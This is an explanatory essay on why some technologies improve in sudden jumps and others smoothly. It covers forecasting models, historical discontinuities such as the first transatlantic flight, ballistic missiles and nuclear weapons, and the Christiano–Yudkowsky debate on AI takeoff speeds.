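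To forecast τ years ahead, they average the last *m* yearly changes and assume that this rate will continue. For *m* greater than 3, the expected squared error is

$$K^2 \cdot \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K^2$ is the variance of the yearly shocks, estimated from the same data. The term τ comes from future shocks, which add up year after year. The term τ²/*m* comes from getting the average rate slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast but shrinks with more past data. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty in the variance.

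With 16 past changes, the expression in brackets is about 1.06 for a forecast one year ahead and 32 for one 16 years ahead. The typical error scales with the square root of this expression, so it is about five and a half times as large at 16 years as at one year.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from various past dates and comparing them with what happened next. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks aren't independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A version of the model that allows for this fits the errors well.

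They then used that version to forecast the price of solar panels. One year ahead, the typical error was about 15%, more than the expected fall of 10%. For 2030, 17 years ahead, they expected the price to fall more than fivefold, with a typical error of just under a factor of three. The long forecast was less precise, but its direction was much more certain. Under the model, there was only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

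The model is much less useful for predicting large jumps. In this dataset, a typical yearly shock equalled roughly one year of progress. The model assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones almost never happen. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of extreme errors in their cost data, so the assumption seems reasonable for these technologies. But under the same assumption, a jump like nuclear weapons would have had almost no chance of happening.

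### Why more data didn't improve the forecasts

Production data improves forecasts of a technology's cost only slightly compared with extending a trend over time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that this law gave the best forecasts, with a plain time trend close behind, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage. Production tends to grow exponentially over time, so it adds little information beyond the date.

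M'Hamdi and Jeong tried the harder task of forecasting whether a particular capability would advance in a particular year. They used 204 capabilities, including many outside their original 29. A simple model used four measures of each capability's record, such as its recent rise and the time since its last advance. A larger model added 20 indicators of products and competition, including the number of leading manufacturers and how far the runner-up was behind. They trained both models only on data from before the year being predicted.

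The larger model did worse in 15 of 19 test years. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with an advance than to a randomly chosen case without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The extra indicators lowered the score by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.074. They also made the model overconfident. When it gave a 30 to 40% chance of an advance, one happened only 10% of the time, though there were just 40 such predictions.

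One likely reason is that the model had too few advances to learn from. The test years contained 262 advances among 2,393 cases, and the earliest training sets had as few as 55 cases. With 24 predictors and so little data, a model can easily fit coincidences. In 2009, only four advances occurred among 80 cases, and the score fell from 0.54 to 0.28. Even without that unusually bad year, the average fall is 0.030.

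Missing data may have made this worse. In 2016, another bad year, nearly a third of the values for the added indicators were missing, compared with 11% in the training data. The model filled these gaps with typical values from earlier years, even though the 2016 sample covered many more types of product than the 2015 sample did.

The indicators may also have measured the wrong things. A catalogue shows what companies decided to sell, but not how many they sold, at what price, or whether customers needed something better. M'Hamdi and Jeong emphasise this explanation and propose collecting such data, but acknowledge that this might not help. Missing information could explain why the forecasts failed to improve, but it explains less well why they got worse and became overconfident. That looks more like a model fitting coincidences.

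The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of competition on progress. Sood and colleagues added five pieces of information to their own model, including the number of competing technologies and the average wait between past steps. The median absolute error fell from 0.20 to 0.13, but the median percentage error rose from 5% to 7%.

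## Why can output jump when a new technology overtakes an old one?

The forecasting models in the previous section extrapolate from a technology's own past performance. But several of the largest jumps that AI Impacts found happened when a new technology overtook an old one. Aeroplanes overtook ships in crossing the Atlantic, missiles overtook aeroplanes, and nuclear bombs overtook chemical ones. Overtaking alone doesn't explain these jumps, because one technology can also overtake another smoothly.

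### Two technologies and one record

Suppose two technologies compete on the same metric, with performance *A*(*t*) for the old one and *B*(*t*) for the new one. The record is whichever is better at the time:

$$R(t) = \max\{A(t),\, B(t)\}$$

If an old technology starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, and a new one starts at 50 and grows by 10%, the new one catches up after about nine years, when both are at about 120. From then on the record, meaning the best performance so far, grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. It doesn't jump, because the two technologies are equal when one passes the other. Someone who measures the record once a year might find it up to four years ahead of the old trend, which is less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

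Guns seem to have overtaken balloons without a large jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) tracks the greatest height reached by any man-made object. The known records for artillery shells rose in a fairly straight line, well below the balloon record until around 1900, and then passed it without jumping ahead by ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Turbojet cars overtook cars with ordinary engines in a similar way. According to Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the first turbojet cars to take the lead were not much faster than their rivals, but they were improving more quickly. Grace guesses that this happens because people introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all.

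To get a jump from two smooth curves, something has to keep the new technology out of the comparison until after it has pulled ahead. An *entry threshold* does this. It is a condition that a technology must meet before its performance counts, such as enough range to cross an ocean. If the new technology meets the condition before the curves cross, nothing changes. If it meets the condition *D* years after they cross, the record jumps from the old curve to the new one. With *a* and *b* as the yearly gains of the old and new technologies (or their growth rates on a logarithmic scale),

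$$\text{size in years} = \frac{(b-a)D}{a} = \left(\frac{b}{a}-1\right)D$$

In the example above, if a threshold delayed the new technology for 20 years after the crossing, the technology would enter at about 4.5 times the old record, 76 years ahead of trend, even though neither technology ever improved suddenly.

The record also starts to follow the steeper curve at the same moment. This model could explain why sharp changes in growth rate in the AI Impacts survey so often coincided with jumps, although sparse data could produce the same pattern.

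### The first flight across the Atlantic

The clearest case is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Passenger liners had been getting faster for about eighty years, and their owners competed for the Blue Riband, a speed title. In AI Impacts' data, the record rose from about 12.6 mph in 1841 to 30 mph in 1909, or about 0.25 mph a year.

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, about as fast as a liner. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Even this overstates its lead, because it compares the aeroplane's top speed with a liner's average speed over thousands of miles.

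But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the shortest non-stop crossing was about 1,600 miles. For the next sixteen years aeroplanes became faster without affecting the Atlantic record. The *Daily Mail* newspaper offered a large prize for the first crossing, suspended it during the First World War and renewed it afterwards, and several teams prepared to fly. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots, or 122 mph (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*), was about four times the liner record.

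A straight line from 30 mph in 1903 to 122 mph in 1919 rises by about 5.9 mph a year, about 23 times as fast as the liners improved. By the formula above, each year that aeroplanes lacked enough range added about 22 years to the jump. Adding the initial six years gives a total of about 350 years, which matches the 351 that AI Impacts measured. The figures match because both use the speed of the 1919 flight, but the calculation still shows how the gap could build up. On the same line, aeroplanes with enough range in 1911 would have produced a jump of about 180 years.

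As in earlier examples, the size of the jump depends on the curve fitted to past data. An exponential curve through the same liner records puts the flight about 100 years ahead of trend instead of 351, which is still a large jump.

The threshold wasn't completely sharp, since an aeroplane could cross in stages, as one crew did a few weeks before Alcock and Brown. The crew's longest flight covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took over ten days, which was slower than a fast liner. To compete on speed, an aeroplane needed to fly most of the way without long stops.

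After 1919 the record followed the aeroplane's own trend, as the model predicts. It rose by about 7 knots a year, compared with 0.2 for liners, and reached 288 knots in 1945. But regular commercial flights across the Atlantic began only after the Second World War, as The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833* describes, and liners remained the main way for passengers to cross until around 1960.

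The transatlantic telegraph had a similar threshold. Telegraphs already worked on land, but a cable that stopped halfway across the ocean was useless. In 1865 a ship laid 1,062 miles of cable before the cable snapped, and messages crossed the ocean no faster than before. Four of the ten events in the survey involve crossing the Atlantic, and the width of the ocean is probably much of the reason.

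### Missiles that had to be fast

For aeroplanes, the threshold was range and the metric was speed. The two could in principle have improved separately, because a slow aeroplane with a large fuel tank could have crossed the Atlantic. A ballistic missile has to be fast to travel that far.

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, like a thrown ball. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, an object launched at speed *v* and angle θ lands at a distance

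$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The lowest launch speed that will cover this distance comes at an angle of 45 degrees, where sin 2θ = 1 and *v* = √(*gR*). At that angle the horizontal part of the speed is *v*/√2, so the average speed across the ocean is

$$v_{\text{crossing}} = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

For 1,600 miles (about 2,575 km), this gives roughly 3,550 metres a second, or 6,900 knots. A Lockheed Constellation aeroplane made the fastest earlier crossing that could have carried a weapon, at 288 knots in 1945. Even the weakest missile that could cross the ocean would therefore have been about 350 years ahead of the trend in aeroplane speeds.

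The first missile to pass the threshold was the Soviet R-7 in 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, which makes the jump about 500 years. The metric includes systems that could have delivered a weapon across the Atlantic, even if none ever did. The R-7's speed is uncertain, but the jump would be less than a century only if its horizontal speed were under 2,314 knots. Fired at 45 degrees, a missile that slow would come down within 300 km, too short a range to cross the Atlantic.

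A missile can cross more slowly if it is launched more steeply, but it then needs a higher launch speed to cover the same distance. To slow the crossing to 2,314 knots, engineers would have needed a launch angle of about 84 degrees and more than twice the minimum launch speed, and they had no reason to build a much more powerful rocket for a slower crossing.

Building the missile earlier would not have avoided the jump either, because aeroplanes were slower then and the missile would still have needed the same minimum speed. The transition could have been smooth only if aeroplanes had been much faster or missiles had arrived much later.

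For the same reason, people could have predicted the jump. In 1954 the American Viking rocket reached 4,300 mph, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Union/Russia*. That was already about 13 times the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, but by the formula above, a missile launched at that speed would travel only about 230 miles. Range grows with the square of launch speed, so a transatlantic missile needed to be about 2.6 times as fast.

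As Grace points out, rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, so a forecaster who followed both could have expected the Atlantic speed record to jump when rockets reached intercontinental range. The forecaster might have been wrong about the date by several years, but would have known roughly how large the jump would be. Someone who looked only at past Atlantic crossings would have seen no sign that it was coming.

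### New physical principles

Most of the jump in explosive power with nuclear weapons came from physics. Weight for weight, explosives went from about twice as powerful as TNT to about 4,500 times as powerful. If anything, these figures understate the jump, because the second is for Fat Man, one of the first nuclear bombs, and counts the weight of the whole bomb, while the figures for chemical explosives count only the explosive.

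Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms, while nuclear reactions change the nuclei, where far more energy is available. In Grace's list of the energy that different materials store per kilogram, the richest chemical fuel is compressed hydrogen, at 142 megajoules. The next entry up is decaying tritium, the weakest nuclear source, at more than 580,000 megajoules.

A large physical advantage doesn't guarantee a jump, as turbojet cars show. The first nuclear explosives could have been so inefficient that they were no better than TNT, and then improved gradually. Grace argues that the chain reaction ruled this out. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If the lump of material is too small, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. A bomb therefore needs a *critical mass*, and a smaller amount doesn't produce even a weak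 nuclear explosion that could be gradually improved.

One reader of Grace's essay objected that very weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy. Another reader replied that the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons in explosive power per unit of weight. It also seems doubtful that a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945, because plutonium and enriched uranium were extremely scarce and a weak bomb would still have needed a lot of one or the other.

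AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts more weight on the energy gap between nuclear and chemical explosives than on the chain reaction, and the numbers support this. Uranium stores about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so Fat Man, at 4,500 times TNT, used only a tiny part of the energy available in nuclear fuel. Because the gap is so large, even a bomb a thousand times weaker per kilogram would have beaten every chemical explosive. The need for a critical mass helps to explain why nobody built such a bomb first.

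Physicists also came to believe in nuclear weapons only from about 1939, when the weapons were already worth an enormous effort. So there was no long period in which governments knew about the idea and spent a little on it each year. Grace suspects that the high minimum quality also increased the spending, just as a customer who would have chosen a small tube of toothpaste may buy a bucket if the shop sells nothing smaller. The war made speed valuable as well, and Grace treats its timing as a coincidence.

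The new technology did not jump ahead on cost. AI Impacts estimates these prices for the explosive power of one ton of TNT, with the early figures in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, average including development | $111,000 |
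| US plan for 3,000 newer weapons | $400 |

These estimates are rough. The price of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The conventional prices leave out casings and other parts, so they understate the cost of ordinary bombs. Still, nothing suggests that the first nuclear bombs were good value. If the last figure is even roughly right, nuclear weapons later became far cheaper than TNT. On this metric they look like an ordinary new technology, which starts out expensive and overtakes the old one as it improves.

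High-temperature superconductors are a different case, because the record could rise without any single material improving. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance only below a certain temperature, which depends largely on the material. That temperature is already close to its final value when the material is discovered, so a single discovery can make the record jump.

Researchers found the first superconductor in 1911: mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin, a few degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the record was about 23 K, and the accepted theory of superconductivity seemed to put the limit at around 30 K. Then in 1986 J. Georg Bednorz and K. Alex Müller, who had given up on the usual alloys and had been studying oxides since 1983, found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this discovery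 26 years ahead of trend. In 1987 a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, superconducted at 93 K, 58 degrees higher. The record had been rising by about 0.41 K a year, so the second jump equaled about 140 years of progress at that rate.

Paul Chu, one of the physicists involved, recalls in *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS* (2026) that this result contradicted all the theoretical predictions of the time. Laboratories weren't equipped for it either. The American Physical Society's history *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* quotes Chu as saying that low-temperature laboratories rarely calibrated their thermometers above 25 K. To confirm the result quickly, the team replaced the liquid helium in its equipment with much warmer liquid nitrogen (77 K) and found that the material still superconducted.

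A forecaster had much less evidence to use than with missiles, because no rival technology was approaching the record and the best available theory was misleading. After the first ceramic, however, a forecaster had good reason to expect further gains, and within two years the record was around 125 K. Grace wonders why the least surprising of these ceramics came first, and guesses that many unremarkable ones exist but only become famous if someone finds them before the better ones.

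Most new science does not seem to cause jumps. Grace estimates, from a quick look at a list, that the twentieth century had about 70 advances in basic science of this importance, and probably far fewer that immediately gave people a new ability. Penicillin was on the list, and AI Impacts found no jump from it. The eight trends in the survey that were closest to basic physics weren't especially prone to jumps either.

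### Projects that nobody had needed before

A record shows the best thing people have built, which may be much worse than the best they could build. If the gap exists because nobody has wanted to pay for something better, it is *unused potential*. A single customer who is willing to pay can then improve the record a lot, with little or no new technology.

The Paris Gun looks like an example. In 1918 the German army used it to shell Paris from about 75 miles away. Its shells rose to 42.3 km, compared with about 17 km for a German naval gun of 1914, a jump that AI Impacts equates to 227 years of progress at the previous rate. The army gave up a lot for this range. Astronautix's *Paris Gun* describes a 125-tonne weapon with a 34-metre barrel, which used 180 kg of powder to fire a 120 kg shell containing only 7 kg of explosive. The barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun could only hit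 targets as large as a city, but that was sufficient to frighten the people of Paris, which was its purpose.

An army that wanted to destroy things would have had little reason to build a gun like the Paris Gun. Grace therefore suggests that one might have been possible for some time before 1918, though this is a guess. Guns did improve later. A research gun in Arizona fired a projectile to an altitude of 180 km in 1966, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest altitude reached by a gun-fired projectile*. But engineers in 1966 had another half-century of knowledge, so their success doesn't show that the Paris Gun was possible in 1900.

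AI Impacts also says it may have missed some gun records between 1900 and 1918. Even if progress had been gradual over the four years after 1914, each year would still have brought more than fifty years of progress at the old rate. The missing guns would have to span a longer period to remove the jump.

Demand also helps explain the jump in span length at the George Washington Bridge. The bridge opened in 1931 between New York and New Jersey, with a main span of 3,501 feet, about 1.9 times the previous record. Car ownership and the suburbs were growing quickly, and ferries still carried traffic across the Hudson River. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* reports that planners correctly predicted traffic of eight million vehicles a year by the time the bridge opened. Tolls repaid the bridge's debt. Few other places had so much traffic waiting to cross such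 a wide river.

Engineers had long believed they could build longer spans than any yet built. In 1869, when the longest span was 1,260 feet, a group of experts reviewed the plans for what became the Brooklyn Bridge. According to Scientific American's *The East River Bridge*, they unanimously saw no insurmountable obstacle to a 1,600-foot span, or to a much longer one. Engineers agreed less about the Hudson. According to Columbia University Libraries' *The Chamber of Commerce of New York*, the chief engineer of an earlier bridge company there called a 3,000-foot span unfeasible, and the Chamber of Commerce set out to prove him wrong.

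Some of the jump also came from better engineering. Othmar Ammann, who designed the bridge, relied on the idea that a long, heavy deck's own weight resists movement, so it needs less stiffening. A suspension bridge's deck was usually about 1/60 as deep as its span, which would have meant nearly 60 feet here. Ammann used 1/350, or about 10 feet. This more flexible design saved nearly $10 million, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge*. The project's projected cost was $55 million. The cables also used stronger wire than those of earlier bridges.

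The bridge is therefore a mixed case, because nobody would have paid for such a long span without the demand, and it would have cost considerably more without the thinner deck. The Golden Gate Bridge reached 4,200 feet only six years later, which suggests that the Hudson bridge was not at the limit of what engineers could build. By contrast, nothing went higher than the Paris Gun's shells until a German V-2 rocket did in 1942. The German army had become interested in long-range rockets partly because the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having another Paris Gun.

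### Slow starts and threatened rivals

Two well-known theories of innovation seem to leave little room for jumps, because in both the new technology starts out worse. Richard Foster, a management consultant, argued in the 1980s that a technology's performance follows an S-curve as people put more effort into it. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a physical limit. A new technology starts its own curve below the old one and catches up as the old one flattens. If every gain in performance along both curves counts toward output, output changes smoothly when the new technology overtakes the old. Real technologies often improve less regularly than this. Sood and Tellis, for example, found that they improved in repeated steps.

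Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, from the 1990s, explains who pays for a new technology while it is still worse. Small disk drives, for example, held much less data than the large drives mainframe makers wanted. Makers of smaller computers bought them anyway because they needed something compact. Those sales paid for improvements until the small drives were good enough for customers who had once rejected them.

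Both theories fit the Atlantic flight better than they first appear to. Early aeroplanes were useless for crossing an ocean, but armies bought them for other purposes, and Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber. Most of the aeroplane's slow start is therefore missing from the Atlantic record. Disruption theory can help explain how a technology gets so far ahead before it passes an entry threshold.

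The theories fit nuclear weapons only on some metrics. Nuclear weapons did start out worse on cost, but the first bombs were already thousands of times more powerful for their weight than any chemical explosive. Nobody could have predicted them from an S-curve for earlier explosives.

Part of the disagreement is over what "discontinuity" means. In their review, Park and Magee found that some writers use the word for a large advantage in price or performance, such as a five- to tenfold improvement, while others use it for an invention that draws on new knowledge. Such an invention need not bring a large advantage in price or performance. Park and Magee's test case is a new type of magnetic sensor for computer storage, a well-known breakthrough in a field that otherwise shows fairly steady exponential growth.

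A new technology is likely to overtake an old one smoothly if its early, poor versions can be measured on the same metric and somebody has a reason to build them. Turbojet cars met both conditions. Any car could try for the land speed record, and a car only slightly faster than the record holder was worth building because it would win. Transatlantic missiles failed the first condition, because a missile had to be fast to cross the Atlantic at all, and nuclear bombs failed the second, because a weak one had little use in 1945.

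The old technology may also improve faster when a new one starts to compete with it. People call this the *sailing ship effect*, after the claim that competition from steamships sped up improvements in sailing ships. Historians dispute how often the effect happens, and even whether steam caused the improvements in sailing ships. If it does happen, it postpones the overtaking and makes any jump smaller. In the earlier example, the new technology entered 20 years after the curves crossed, at 4.5 times the record. If the old technology had grown by 4% a year instead of 2% over those 20 years, the new one would have entered at about three times the record. The jump would then have equaled about 29 years of progress at 4%, instead of 76 years at 2%.

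This kind of response matters less when the new technology is already far ahead. If liners had doubled their rate of improvement after 1909, they would have reached about 35 mph by 1919, but Alcock and Brown's flight across the Atlantic that year would still have been three and a half times as fast.

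## Why do many technologies improve smoothly?

AI Impacts looked for jumps, yet almost half of the trends it studied had none equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This is partly because people rarely wait for the best version of something if they can sell a slightly worse one now. The rest of the explanation is mostly arithmetic, since a metric that depends on many parts, or on many people's work, can improve steadily even when the individual contributions are uneven.

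### The slightly worse version

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that very capable AI will probably arrive through a continuous acceleration and not a sudden breakthrough. The core of the argument would apply equally well to batteries or aeroplanes. It has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version.
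2. The slightly worse version is almost as valuable.
3. Many people are trying to build something of the kind.

If all three hold, somebody will build the slightly worse version first, and a slightly worse one before that, so the record rises in small steps. A company that can sell a battery with 95% of the planned capacity this year has little reason to wait for the last 5%, and if it waits, a competitor will probably sell one first.

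Several of the jumps in the previous section happened where one of these premises failed. The second premise fails when there is an entry threshold. An aeroplane with 90% of the range needed to cross the Atlantic was easier to build than one with the full range, but it was useless for a non-stop crossing. The first premise seems to have failed for superconductors, because a ceramic that superconducts at 60 K isn't obviously easier to find than one that does so at 93 K. The third failed for the Paris Gun, because hardly anyone wanted to shell a city from 75 miles away.

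The argument gives the order of events but not the time between them. If a technology improves by 10% a year, a version that is 10% worse arrives about 13 months earlier. If it improves tenfold a year, that version arrives only 17 days earlier. Both trends are equally smooth on a logarithmic plot, but the faster one gives little warning of the better version.

Christiano's forecast for AI therefore includes a timescale. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, and he expects it to double over a full four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Scott Alexander's account of the later debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), reports that Christiano still saw about a one in three chance of a faster transition.

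### Averaging over many gains

Progress can also be smooth for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent gains, each with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The total has mean *nm* and standard deviation *s*√*n*, so its spread relative to its mean is

$$\frac{s\sqrt{n}}{nm} = \frac{s}{m\sqrt{n}}$$

If gains are very uneven, with *s* = 2*m*, and there are four a year, the relative spread is 100%, so years with almost no progress and years with twice the usual amount are both common. With 400 gains a year, the relative spread is only 10%. Each gain is just as unpredictable, but the large and small ones mostly average out over the year.

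Real technologies improve less smoothly than the assumptions above imply. In the cost data that Farmer and Lafond collected, a typical yearly shock was about as large as a year's progress, a relative spread of about 100%. Under those assumptions, a spread that large would mean only about four gains a year. Most of these industries surely had more than four useful ideas a year, so either the gains weren't independent or a few were much larger than the rest.

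Gains are correlated when they share a cause, such as a research budget, a new machine tool or a war. If every pair of gains has correlation ρ, the relative spread becomes

$$\frac{s}{m}\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

A thousand laboratories that all depend on the same chip supplier will tend to have good and bad years together, so their gains will be correlated. With *s* = 2*m* and a correlation of only 0.1, 400 gains have a relative spread of 64%, compared with 10% if they were independent. Adding more gains hardly reduces the spread, which never falls below 63%.

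Rare, enormous gains cause a different problem. Suppose a field makes 400 gains a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 10,000 units and is otherwise worth 1. Nearly every year brings exactly 400 units, but about once in 25 years the field makes 26 times its usual progress. A twenty-year record has a 45% chance of containing no such year. In that case, anyone who estimated *s* from the record would get zero and conclude that the field was perfectly predictable. A smooth history is therefore good evidence against frequent jumps, but much weaker evidence against rare ones.

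### Bottlenecks

A breakthrough in one part of a system may do little for the whole. Suppose a computer program takes 100 seconds, and one part of it takes 20 of them. If a programmer makes that part instant, the program still takes 80 seconds, so it runs only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a part takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *q* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

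$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/q}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the speedup from improving one part of a program is limited by the share of the running time that part takes. To make a program ten times as fast, a programmer has to speed up parts that take at least 90% of the running time, which usually means making many separate improvements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a much more abrupt transition than Christiano does, made a similar point about vaccines in 2021. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, because most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it.

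But bottlenecks can also lead to a late jump, because equal engineering achievements speed up a process more as fewer slow stages remain. Suppose a process has five stages that take equally long, and engineers make them instant one at a time. The first success makes the process 1.25 times as fast. The next three multiply its speed by 1.33, 1.5 and 2, and the last removes all the remaining time.

If AI takes over the stages of a job one by one, the last stage that needs a person could be a bottleneck like this. Christiano doubts it, because he expects people to be adding only modestly to a process's output by the time they leave it altogether. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how people stopped mattering in Go. Whether the last stage holds up the process depends largely on whether the process can be rearranged around it. A factory can gradually give its workers less to do, but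 if the law requires a person to approve every item, the delay remains until the law changes.

### Searching for better designs

The ideas so far explain why progress might be smooth, but not why so many metrics follow the same few curves. In 1986 the economist John Muth showed that one of these curves can come from little more than trial and error.

Imagine that the cost of making a part could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Engineers try designs at random and keep the cheapest. After *t* tries, the lowest cost is on average

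$$\frac{1}{t+1}$$

If each try produces a design whose cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest cost found is on average 0.5 after one try, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. Each doubling of the number of tries roughly halves the lowest cost. Improvements become rarer as the best design gets better. When the lowest cost is 0.01, only one try in a hundred will improve on it.

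James McNerney and colleagues (2011) extended this to products whose parts affect each other. A more powerful engine, for instance, may need stronger mountings and a bigger radiator. In their model, each attempt changes *k* linked parts at once and gives each a new random cost. The engineers keep the change only if the total cost of those parts falls.

Let *C* be the current cost of the group. When *C* is small, the chance that *k* random costs add up to less than *C* is proportional to *C* raised to the power *k*. When an attempt does succeed, it reduces the cost by an amount proportional to *C*. Multiplying the two gives the average progress per attempt, where *a* is a constant:

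$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -a\,C^{k+1}$$

The solution, once *t* is large, is

$$C \propto t^{-1/k}$$

For a part that engineers can change on its own, *k* is 1, and doubling the number of attempts halves the cost as before. For groups of three linked parts, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by about 21%, and for groups of ten, it cuts the cost by only 7%. More complicated designs improve more slowly because a change that helps one part is likely to make another worse.

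The model can produce smooth progress or sudden steps. The cost of a single part falls in steps, and after many tries its relative spread is about 100%. If a product has 100 parts that improve independently, the averaging formula gives a relative spread of about 10% for the total cost. But McNerney and colleagues found that a few highly connected parts can slow the improvement of the rest. The product's cost then stays flat for long periods and falls suddenly when one of these parts improves.

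**Wright's law** follows if engineers make attempts in proportion to how much they produce. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. With *x* as total past production, the law is

$$\text{cost} \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

In the search model, α is 1/*k*, so a 20% fall per doubling corresponds to groups of about three linked parts. That number shouldn't be taken too literally, because a different distribution of possible costs would give a different exponent. The useful result is the shape of the curve, which is the same for a wide range of products.

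**Moore's law**, in its general form, says that a technology improves by a constant percentage each year. It follows from Wright's law when total production grows exponentially. If production so far grows as $e^{gt}$, then

$$\text{cost} \propto \left(e^{gt}\right)^{-\alpha} = e^{-\alpha g t}$$

If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by between 10 and 11% a year. The two laws make different predictions when production stops growing exponentially. If a factory starts making the same number of units every year, each doubling of its total output takes longer than the last. Wright's law then predicts that the cost will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling at the same rate.

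In the search model, progress depends on the number of attempts, not on how much time passes. Yudkowsky has made much the same argument about computer chips. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he asked whether chips would still take 1.5 years to double in density if the researchers could think a million times as fast. At that speed, they would do 1.5 years of thinking in about 47 seconds. Alexander adds that other inputs, presumably including experiments and factories, would then determine the rate of progress.

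The search model predicts a smaller improvement than a simple speed-up would. If a product has three linked parts, a million times as many attempts would make it only a hundred times cheaper. That could still be an enormous jump when measured against time, though not when measured against the number of attempts.

### Smooth for whom?

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in late 2021, one of Yudkowsky's main objections was that a trend often looks smooth only after someone has worked out what to plot. To illustrate this, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. When it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about progress on a benchmark, but when it rises from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Researchers later find the right metric and see that the rate of progress was the same throughout.

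Christiano responded by proposing that they choose the metric beforehand. He offered to forecast benchmark scores, revenue or almost anything else Yudkowsky named, and to bet on the results. Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying that the theory's confident predictions were about much more powerful AI than existed then, and that almost anything might happen before that point.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which they clearly disagreed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and both had thought it unlikely. The bet was also about how fast AI would improve, so its outcome doesn't show whether the progress was smooth.

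Hindsight can't explain every smooth trend. People cared about the price of solar panels long before anyone fitted a curve to it, and Farmer and Lafond's forecasts used only data from before the period they predicted. Hindsight is a much stronger objection for a metric like pretraining loss, which matters to most people only because of the abilities that come with it.

Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that a technology's predecessors should be nearly as useful as the technology itself. An AI system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas it needs and still not work. No cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' earlier machines weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

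Part of this disagreement is about what "slightly worse" means. Yudkowsky's examples are slightly incomplete designs, and Christiano had no strong view about those. His claim was about performance. Whatever a powerful system can do, an earlier system could do almost as well, though its design might be quite different. Bitcoin arguably fits this claim, because the smaller cryptocurrency with a tenth of the transactions was Bitcoin itself a few years earlier.

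The Wright brothers are a better example for Yudkowsky, since nobody had even a much slower aeroplane to sell in 1902. They also show how much depends on the third premise, because many people worked on transport in 1903 but very few worked on powered flight. Yudkowsky thinks that the most important advances often come from such neglected areas, even in industries where total spending is huge. Christiano accepts that this sometimes happens, but expects such advances to account for only a small share of progress, and even less where a lot of money is at stake.

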